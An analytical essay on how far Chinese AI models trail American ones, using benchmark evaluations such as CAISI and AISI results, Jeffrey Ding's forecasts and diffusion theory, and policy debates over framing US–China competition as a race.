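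CAISI rates models like students taking an exam, giving model i an ability θᵢ and task j a difficulty δⱼ. It assumes the chance of success is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ turns any number into a probability. It fits the abilities and difficulties to the results, then looks for the American model whose ability is closest to V4's. Every 400 points on its scale multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.5, scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about fourteen times V4's odds of solving a given task.

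CAISI is hardly neutral, since NIST, its parent agency, says it exists partly to advance American leadership in AI. But it committed to its tests before seeing the results, and two of them used tasks that were not public. GPT-5.5 did much better than V4 on both. On PortBench, which tests how well a model rewrites software in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent and V4 scored 44. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, they scored 79 and 46. On three public mathematics tests, they averaged 98 and 96.

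Those mathematics scores also help explain why a gap of many months can look tiny in percentages. Once both countries' models get nearly everything right, a test can't separate them. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported Bloomberg Intelligence's finding that the performance gap fell from 9 per cent in May 2026 to 6 per cent in June, after averaging 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. The state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3 per cent in October. Converting such percentages into months requires knowing how quickly scores on the same tests had been rising.

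Differences in how companies release their models also complicate comparisons. The leading Chinese models are mostly open-weight, so outsiders can test them on their own computers, whereas American companies keep their best models closed and have some that the public cannot yet use. Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. The model scored 57 per cent on a test of writing software exploits, compared with 21 per cent for GLM-5.2. Measurements that count only public releases will understate an American lead of this kind, and may also understate Chinese laboratories' capabilities if they have unreleased models of their own.

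Chinese developers can also train on the answers of American models, which is called distillation. This lets a follower get close to the leader cheaply, but it may not transfer every skill equally well. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) found that Kimi K3 never gained full control of a target in 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the leading American models did so in 20 on average. The Decoder suggested distillation as a possible explanation. If that is right, scores on familiar tests make Kimi K3 look closer to the frontier than it is.

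### The case that China had nearly caught up

One of the fullest arguments for a small gap is Alvin Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, spent 35 years building technology businesses in China. He wrote that the gap had shrunk from 12–14 months to "roughly two to three months" by spring 2026, while the US was tightening its chip controls. He argued that the Chinese models released around the Lunar New Year were within a few per cent of the best American models, at about a tenth of the price. In April, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese. He thought ByteDance and Kuaishou were well ahead of OpenAI and Google in video generation.

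Graylin also challenged people who credit China's progress to copying. He noted that researchers in China publish more than 40 per cent of the world's AI papers, and that about half of the world's AI researchers were born and educated there. American laboratories distil one another's models too, and the American company Cursor built a coding model by adapting Kimi K2.5. More broadly, he argued that any lead would be temporary because competitors can reproduce software, and that chip controls were pushing China to build its own supply chain.

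Other observers agreed with parts of this. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said China might be only "months" behind, according to eWeek's *China's 'AI Tigers' Pounce*. Stanford's 2026 AI Index described the performance gap as effectively closed, according to State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, stressed that China has dozens of strong developers, compared with three American "frontier champions". That point is hard to dispute, since four models from three companies led China's field within nine months.

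The figure of two or three months is much less well supported. Graylin didn't name a test for it, and DeepSeek said V4 was further behind than that. OpenRouter's rankings measure what developers pay for, so a cheap model can do well there without being the best. Graylin's evidence on video is more persuasive, but it concerns a different kind of system from those in the table. The official measurements point to a lag of roughly four to eight months in the first half of 2026.

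That range may not have lasted. AISI warned that its figures were not a prediction of whether open models would soon match the unusually large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation. The article appeared only seven weeks after China Daily's record-low figure of 3 per cent.

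### How Ding's claims fared

Ding, Toner and Xiao were right in June 2023 that Chinese language models trailed American ones, but their estimate of "years, not months" was probably wrong when they made it. The gap on Epoch AI's index never exceeded fourteen months from 2023 onwards.

The article used the capability gap to defend regulation, but China needed far less time to catch up than the article implied. The gap could have been as large as claimed and then closed unusually fast, and Chinese models did score far below foreign ones in some tests that spring. By 2026, a six-month pause would have used up most or all of the lead that CAISI measured.

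The related expectation that America would stay in front has held up. When The Decoder reported on Epoch AI's index, every model to top it since 2023 had been American, and in August 2026 Kimi K3 ranked third, behind two American models. GLM-5.2 did top one ranking for agentic coding, in which a model does programming work by itself, so America no longer leads on every test. The article's image of a cyclist in the leaders' slipstream describes R1 quite well, since R1 followed o1 so closely.

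Chips have been the most durable of the obstacles they named. In a 2024 interview, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. MERICS, a German research institute on China, found that Chinese AI chips still fell short of Nvidia's and that hardware problems were holding back wider use of Chinese models. Even Graylin put China's chip industry one to two generations behind. *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices* (Gordon, 2026) reported that DeepSeek released V4 with "full support" from Huawei's chips, but that does not establish that DeepSeek trained it on them. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that Huawei's founder wants China to be more than 70 per cent self-sufficient across the semiconductor supply chain by 2028.

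The effect of the export controls is harder to judge. Graylin treats the shrinking gap as evidence that they failed, but Chinese laboratories might have caught up completely without them. The controls also gave those laboratories a reason to use chips more efficiently. Still, the record rules out the idea that a shortage of chips would keep Chinese models years behind.

Ding's 2018 index gave China 5.8 for hardware and the US 46.2, a ratio of one to eight. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that China had about 15 per cent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it had identified and the US about 75 per cent, or one to five. The two ratios measure different things, so the change doesn't show that China's position improved. Ding's score reflected chip production and funding, whereas Epoch AI counted installed AI chips, whoever made them, so a country could do well by importing them all. Epoch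 AI's data also covered only a fraction of the world's total. Both measures suggest a large American advantage in hardware, which makes the small gap between the two countries' models more surprising.

Censorship turned out to be a poor guide to capability. It may have affected release dates, but it didn't prevent Chinese companies from training strong models. It does affect what Chinese chatbots will say. ChinaTalk's *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots* quotes one answer that describes China's national leaders as the common choice of the people and disrespect towards them as illegal. A model that gives such answers can still solve hard mathematics problems. Open weights also let foreigners undo some of the censorship, as the American company Perplexity did when it retrained R1 and released the result under the name "1776".

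The shortage of good Chinese text mattered even less. By late 2024, open models from Alibaba and DeepSeek were beating foreign open-weight models on Chinese-language questions. This objection was weak from the start because developers could always train bilingual models.

### Ding's response

Ding was paying attention to DeepSeek before investors were. On 9 December 2024, in the ChinAI issue *Chinese open source models lead foreign ones*, he recommended an interview with Liang and named DeepSeek among the Chinese companies that had "really impressed lately". Most of the issue was a translation of a report by SuperCLUE, a Chinese group that tests models on Chinese-language tasks. SuperCLUE found that the gap between the best Chinese and foreign models had fallen from 30.12 per cent in May 2023 to 1.29 per cent in August 2024. OpenAI's o1 then widened it to 8 per cent. On the hardest questions,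 o1-preview scored 64.89 and the best Chinese model 51.09, a difference Ding called "quite substantial".

Six weeks later R1 had removed much of that advantage. In January 2025 Ding devoted one issue of ChinAI to the "cruel reality" facing Chinese AI chip companies and another, dated the day of R1's release, to DeepSeek and its smaller rival ModelBest. Later that year, *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?*, issue 308, translated an essay from the *Beijing Cultural Review*. The essay cited DeepSeek as evidence that innovation doesn't depend on the amount of capital, and contrasted its open models with America's "monopolistic tech capital". Ding thought some of the comparisons "overly crude" but considered the magazine influential enough to be worth reading. Marianne Lu of RAND, an American research organisation, wrote the issue's analysis.

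Ding returned to DeepSeek when V4 came out. Issue 356, "DeepSeek as Road Builder" (April 2026), featured two Chinese articles, one of them a warning not to underestimate DeepSeek or overestimate Nvidia. Issue 359, in May, covered DeepSeek's "Huawei-like" mission.

Ding does not appear to have publicly revised the claim that China was years behind. The obvious occasion was the December 2024 issue of his newsletter, which reported SuperCLUE figures that began in May 2023, a month before the *Foreign Affairs* article, and showed the gap almost disappearing within fifteen months. He did not mention the article, but he gave readers evidence against his own estimate before R1 drew wide attention to the narrowing gap.

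### The dispute on LessWrong

Some people demanded a public reckoning, though not from Ding. *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and the dangers of AI, accused the community of confidently underrating China and then failing to admit it. The post asked how many members had supported pausing AI development because they thought only Western laboratories mattered. Its examples included Connor Leahy, who runs an AI safety company and had said there was "no appreciable risk" from non-Western countries, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about superintelligence.

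Several replies disputed the examples. Leahy answered that his remark had described the situation two years earlier, when only American companies were stoking a race. Another writer said he had merely observed that a 793-page report by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission gave no evidence that China was racing to build AGI. One sympathetic commenter agreed that people had been wrong to think Chinese AI "too far behind to matter", but objected that this did not prove China would refuse to slow down.

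That commenter had found the post's main weakness, which is that it conflates what Chinese companies can build with what China's government wants. R1 is good evidence of what the companies can build but little evidence of what the government wants. The post does not name Ding among its failed forecasters, and most of its quotations concern China's intentions, which his 2023 claim did not address. Its criticism applies to him only on capability, where "years, not months" was a more specific error than most of the remarks the post collected.

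## Since late 2024: how policymakers and AI safety strategists used or rejected the diffusion argument

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which had heard Ding testify in 2019 and 2023, advised Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to AGI. A week later, Ding presented his book's argument that countries gain more from spreading a technology than from inventing it first (GovAI, *Book Talk*, 2024).

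In its advice, the Commission assumes that the race has a finish line and that the first country to cross it wins. Ding denies both assumptions. Even so, the people who used the diffusion argument after 2024 were more powerful than those who had used his capability estimates, though many of them drew conclusions that he rejects.

### Prizes and reviews

GovAI grew out of the Oxford programme where Ding had worked, so its invitation is weak evidence that the book had reached new readers. Recognition from political scientists is stronger evidence. GW Today's *GW Professor Wins Lepgold Prize* (2025) announced that the book had won Georgetown University's award for the best book in international relations. Chong's *Technology Diffusion, Not Innovation* reports that when Ding collected the prize that November, he concluded that the US led China in several areas of diffusion, although their models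 were generally on par. This assessment differs greatly from the earlier estimate of "years, not months", but Chong does not record Ding mentioning that estimate.

*Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues 2025), published in the journal *Asia Policy*, contains reviews of Ding's book and his reply. Daniel Drezner, a political scientist at Tufts, agreed that scholars had paid too much attention to leading industries. But he thought policymakers could do little with the theory, because people recognise general-purpose technologies mainly in hindsight and their benefits take decades to arrive. He also found the book "devoid of politics", since it doesn't discuss who wins and loses when a technology spreads.

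Ding replied that researchers can spot such technologies early by counting the patent classes in which their vocabulary appears. He also said that leaders can use the theory to see what to avoid, such as turning away Chinese students who would add to America's supply of AI engineers. He largely agreed with Drezner on politics. The benefits of adoption are spread thinly across an economy, while a policy that favours one industry benefits a smaller group. This helps explain why companies lobby harder for chip factories than for community colleges.

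Another reviewer, David Kang, objected to the example of Japan. By his figures, Japan had about a third of America's population and would have needed three times America's output per person to match its total output, while China, with four times America's population, needs only a quarter of America's output per person. Ding answered that power depends on efficiency as well as size, and that China's economy is now about 65 per cent as large as America's, while Japan's peaked at 71 per cent.

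That doesn't fully answer the objection. If China has four times America's population and 65 per cent of its output, its output per person is about 16 per cent of America's, so it could match America's total output by reaching 25 per cent. Japan had already reached about 85 per cent, so it had much less room to grow by catching up. But Kang also based his optimism about China on its rapid productivity growth between 1978 and 2007, a period that ends just before the slowdown Ding had described to the Senate.

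### Microsoft's "diffusion race"

The best evidence that Ding's book influenced a powerful organisation comes from Microsoft. When Brad Smith, the company's president, interviewed Ding on his podcast, *Tools and Weapons*, he said he had taken a copy from his son, who worked at RAND. Microsoft then bought 600 more, and Smith gave one to its chief executive, Satya Nadella.

Microsoft's *The golden opportunity for American AI* (January 2025) follows Ding's book closely. It covers the same three industrial revolutions and explains each by how workers learned new skills. Apprenticeships spread ironworking in Britain, land-grant colleges trained the engineers who spread machine tools in America, and computer science departments later did the same for software. Microsoft is unlikely to have arrived independently at the unusual pairing of land-grant colleges and machine tools.

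Smith took the argument to the Senate Commerce Committee in May. In his written testimony, *Winning the AI race* (Smith 2025), he argued that the countries that benefit most from a technology are not necessarily those that invent it. He asked for AI training in schools and community colleges so that America could win "the AI diffusion race". Neither Microsoft text names Ding.

Smith also told the senators that the winner would be whoever's technology was "most broadly adopted in the rest of world" (Axios, 2025). That claim is not part of Ding's theory, which is about how widely a country uses a technology at home. Ding said on the podcast that a country following his theory shouldn't worry much about who supplies the technology. If factories in Kenya use American AI, Kenya gets the productivity gains, while America gets sales and perhaps influence.

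Microsoft has an interest in exports. Smith asked the government to remove the numerical caps that the Biden administration's confusingly named AI Diffusion Rule had placed on chip shipments to countries such as Switzerland and India. The January post also warned against slowing American companies with "heavy-handed regulations", which is similar to an argument that Ding had told senators was unsound.

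The Trump administration used "diffusion" much as Microsoft did. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said that winning meant the world would run on "the American technology stack, rather than China's", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. The administration could therefore believe in an AI race while doubting that AGI was the goal.

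The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, also identifies slow adoption, rather than a shortage of good models, as the main bottleneck, but its opening line declares a race for "global dominance". The plan doesn't cite Ding. He welcomed its attention to adoption, but in South China Morning Post's *China vs. USA* (2026), he compared the plan to treating a sprained ankle while the patient bleeds to death, because he thought other Trump policies had done far more damage to America's capacity to spread AI.

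RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) contains Ding's own proposals and calls for a national strategy for a "diffusion marathon" rather than a sprint to AGI. The paper still describes a race, but one without a clear finish line, which removes much of the reason to put speed before caution.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are closer to Ding's position. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, and credits Ding with showing how much countries differ in their ability to spread innovations. They had already built careers on scepticism about AI hype, so his work supported a view they largely held. Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025) reports that Ding's book attracted the attention of Rishi Sunak, a former British prime minister, but does not describe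 what he did with it.

### The claim that China leads in diffusion

Ding uses diffusion theory to argue that America is in a good position, but a growing number of analysts accept the theory and conclude that China is winning. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) argued that the ability to deploy AI at scale decides who gains power and that China "may already be years ahead", citing its use of AI in factories, ports, power grids and hospitals.

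Much of this case rests on "AI Plus", a plan that China's State Council issued in August 2025 to use AI in every major industry. It aims for smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. In December eight ministries followed with a plan for manufacturing. Hao Chen, a Harvard researcher who co-wrote a paper on the strategy with Meg Rithmire, calls its targets "extraordinarily granular" in the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen*. The targets extend to individual production processes in shipbuilding, steel and textiles.

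Chen calls diffusion the "end game" and thinks China's political system suits it. Beijing sets a goal, local governments compete to meet it, state investors fund the companies, and large manufacturers agree to try the products. Several Chinese makers of humanoid robots have already produced more than 1,000 units and won contracts with companies such as the carmaker BYD.

The other part of the case is that Chinese products are cheap. In Asia Global Institute's *Overcapacity is China’s biggest AI advantage* (2026), the legal scholar Angela Zhang argued that China's overproduction makes drones, electric cars and robots so cheap that people adopt them quickly, and the machines then collect data for training better systems. Open-weight models also speed adoption abroad. Smith told the Financial Times, in *Microsoft warns that China is winning AI race outside the west*, that emerging markets had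 rapidly adopted DeepSeek's technology.

This evidence gives more reason to expect fast adoption than to say it has happened. A target shows only what a government wants. A thousand robots is a small number in Chinese manufacturing, and Chen himself says that humanoids still lack dexterity and models that understand physical space, which he thinks could take five to ten years to fix. DeepSeek's popularity in Africa, like Microsoft's exports, doesn't measure productivity at home.

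In *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*, Guo and Xu (2026) draw the opposite conclusion from Zhang about the same overcapacity. They argue that an industrial revolution needs strong demand as well as supply. High American wages give companies a reason to automate, while China has falling prices, high unemployment and households with too little to spend. They also point to cloud computing, where the three largest American providers had about 63 per cent of the world market in mid-2025 and Chinese providers had 8 per cent.

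Their point about demand is serious, because a factory that can't sell its output has little reason to reorganise around AI. But falling prices can also push manufacturers to cut costs by automating, so weak demand could slow adoption in some industries and speed it up in others. Their claim that industrial revolutions happen only under advanced democratic capitalism is less convincing, because most British adults could not vote during the first one.

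In comparable figures for the first half of 2025, Microsoft estimated that 26.3 per cent of working-age Americans and 15.4 per cent of working-age Chinese used generative AI, according to THE Journal's *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026). Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) reported that the American figure had risen to 31.3 per cent by the first quarter of 2026. Because China has more than four times as many working-age people, its lower share in the first half of 2025 still meant more than twice as many users.

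Microsoft's estimates are based on activity on Windows computers, adjusted for other devices. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that coverage is limited in parts of China. More importantly, the estimates measure how many people have used a chatbot or similar product. They exclude most of the uses that the Stimson Center and Chen have in mind, such as running a port's cranes with AI. The United Arab Emirates ranks first in the world, at 70.1 per cent in early 2026. The American lead is therefore evidence about everyday use of generative AI, but it provides little evidence about industrial use, for which neither side has a good comparison.

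Singer, in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, warns that faster diffusion could also accelerate social unrest in China. Chen found local officials largely silent about job losses. Many factory workers are migrants without local residency rights, so officials in the cities where they work have little political responsibility for them.

### The objection from AGI

Many AI safety strategists could accept everything Ding writes about electricity and still reject his conclusion. They think AI may differ from earlier technologies because it can help to improve itself. Their argument has four premises:

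1. AI will soon be able to do most AI research.
2. Progress will then become so fast that a lead of a few months turns into a large difference in capability.
3. The leader will be able to convert that capability into military or economic power without waiting for ordinary businesses to adopt it.
4. It will be able to do so before its rivals catch up, and then to stay ahead.

If all four are true, one country could gain decisive power while most companies were still working out how to use AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known version of this argument in his 2024 essay "Situational Awareness", warning that the free world's survival was at stake. The same year, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that a group of allied countries build powerful AI quickly while denying their rivals chips. *2028*, a policy paper Anthropic published in May 2026,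 argued that there was "only a limited period of time to set the conditions of the competition". According to a hostile article in The Daily Wire, the company treated domestic adoption as one of four fronts in that competition but intelligence as the decisive one.

Ding discussed diffusion and the supposed arms race with the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, in *Inside China's AI Strategy* (Future of Life Institute 2025). His fullest reply to the AGI argument was issue 360 of ChinAI, *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (Ding 2026), where he compared Anthropic's certainty to the religious dogmatism he had known as a young evangelical.

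He pointed out that Amodei had predicted in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans would arrive in 2026 or 2027, whereas the new paper was about 2028. He also wrote that people in the field had been telling him since 2017 that AGI was two years away. That is a good reason to distrust precise dates but a weaker reason to expect a long wait, because AI systems in 2026 could do far more research than those of 2017.

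Ding still argued that reorganising work would take time, even if AI could improve itself. His new example was an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a software product without writing any of the code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up "AI slop", and their main job became designing the environment in which AI agents worked. Ding reasoned that if three engineers had to change their jobs this much, a whole economy or military would need a long time to adapt.

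The example also helps the AGI argument, which requires only a few laboratories to reorganise, not a whole economy, since three people built a working product with AI-written code. One reader commented that Ding's book had shaped their thinking but that he was dismissive of rapid self-improvement, apart from one sentence. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, who praised the book in *Asia Policy*, had likewise asked whether AI could drive its own diffusion by replacing workers.

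Ding's reply to Anthropic is strongest on military power. Anthropic had written that a government could put a new capability into the field "in weeks, not years". Ding answered that electricity took decades to transform armed forces, mostly through communication, transport and logistics rather than spectacular weapons. An army has to train soldiers, buy equipment and change its plans, however capable its AI is. But he had told senators in 2023 that it might be right to put innovation first for military power. Hacking is a harder case for him, because a small unit can use a capable model almost at once. Ding doubts that AI will help attackers more than defenders, and notes that when Mozilla used Anthropic's Mythos to look for flaws in its software, it found that many of its systems were relatively well protected.

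He has less to say about whether a leader could stay ahead. The gap at the frontier is small, which suggests the leader would have only months to act. Whether that is enough time depends on how fast automated research is, which can't be inferred from the history of electricity.

The disagreement affects the case for chip controls. Ding argues that the controls look worse if AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, because China has time to build its own chip industry. Chen reports that Chinese suppliers' share of the country's AI chip market rose from under 10 per cent before the 2022 controls to nearly 50 per cent three years later. If decisive AI arrives in two years, the growth of China's chip industry hardly matters.

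Ding also questioned whether a big American lead would make AI safer. He cited a paper by Armstrong and colleagues that models AI development as a race. In that model, when teams don't know one another's progress, adding competitors increases the danger at low levels of capability but reduces it at higher ones. Ding also warned that tighter chip controls would make it harder to cooperate with China on safety, and he thought Anthropic should at least acknowledge this.

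### Other reasons to reject the race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies global risks from AI, objects to the race narrative because he thinks it misrepresents China. He calls the idea of a race to decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. A Transformer article that draws on a paper he co-wrote notes that AI Plus doesn't mention AGI and that Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a state-led AGI project would require. Alvin Graylin called the claim that China would keep going if America slowed down "complete BS" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*.

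This is evidence against a Chinese Manhattan Project in the near future, but it is less reassuring about the long term. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and the Chinese government promised in its March 2026 five-year plan to "explore" ways of developing general AI. The government could also change its mind, as Aschenbrenner expected. Ding's argument has an advantage here because it doesn't depend on knowing what Chinese leaders intend.

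In "The Real AI Race", a 2025 article for *Foreign Affairs*, Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief under Biden, and Jim Mitre of RAND argued that America would need more than innovation to compete with China. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* similarly describes five races, in which America has a narrow lead in the one for AGI but a more precarious position in the other four. Analysts who reason this way accept much of what Ding says about adoption, but they want America to compete in more areas rather than abandon the race.

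### Race language in Washington

Ding's institutional connections gave his views little influence over Biden's China policy. Transformer, citing a report in *Wired*, traces the 2022 chip controls partly to Jason Matheny, who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, and to Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who had worked at CSET. Ding had worked at both places. After ChatGPT's release, senior officials increasingly worried that China might reach AGI first, the possibility that the diffusion theory addresses least. Chhabra later joined Anthropic. In December 2025 he told the Senate that China's Communist Party was "mobilizing vast national resources" to catch up with and overtake America (Chhabra 2025).

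Companies had more immediate reasons to talk about a race. According to Transformer, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. In its submission on the AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every policy proposal, including one for looser copyright rules on training data.

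Other companies cited competition with China as a reason to oppose regulation. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website with the warning that SB 1047, a Californian bill to require safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". Toner, Xiao and Ding had argued against that kind of claim in 2023. In August 2025 the same firm and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a political fund that raised more than $100 million, partly to oppose policies that they said would help China gain AI superiority.

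The language also affected the debate in China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House released its Action Plan. A Chinese participant told one meeting there that the plan's opening line about global dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.
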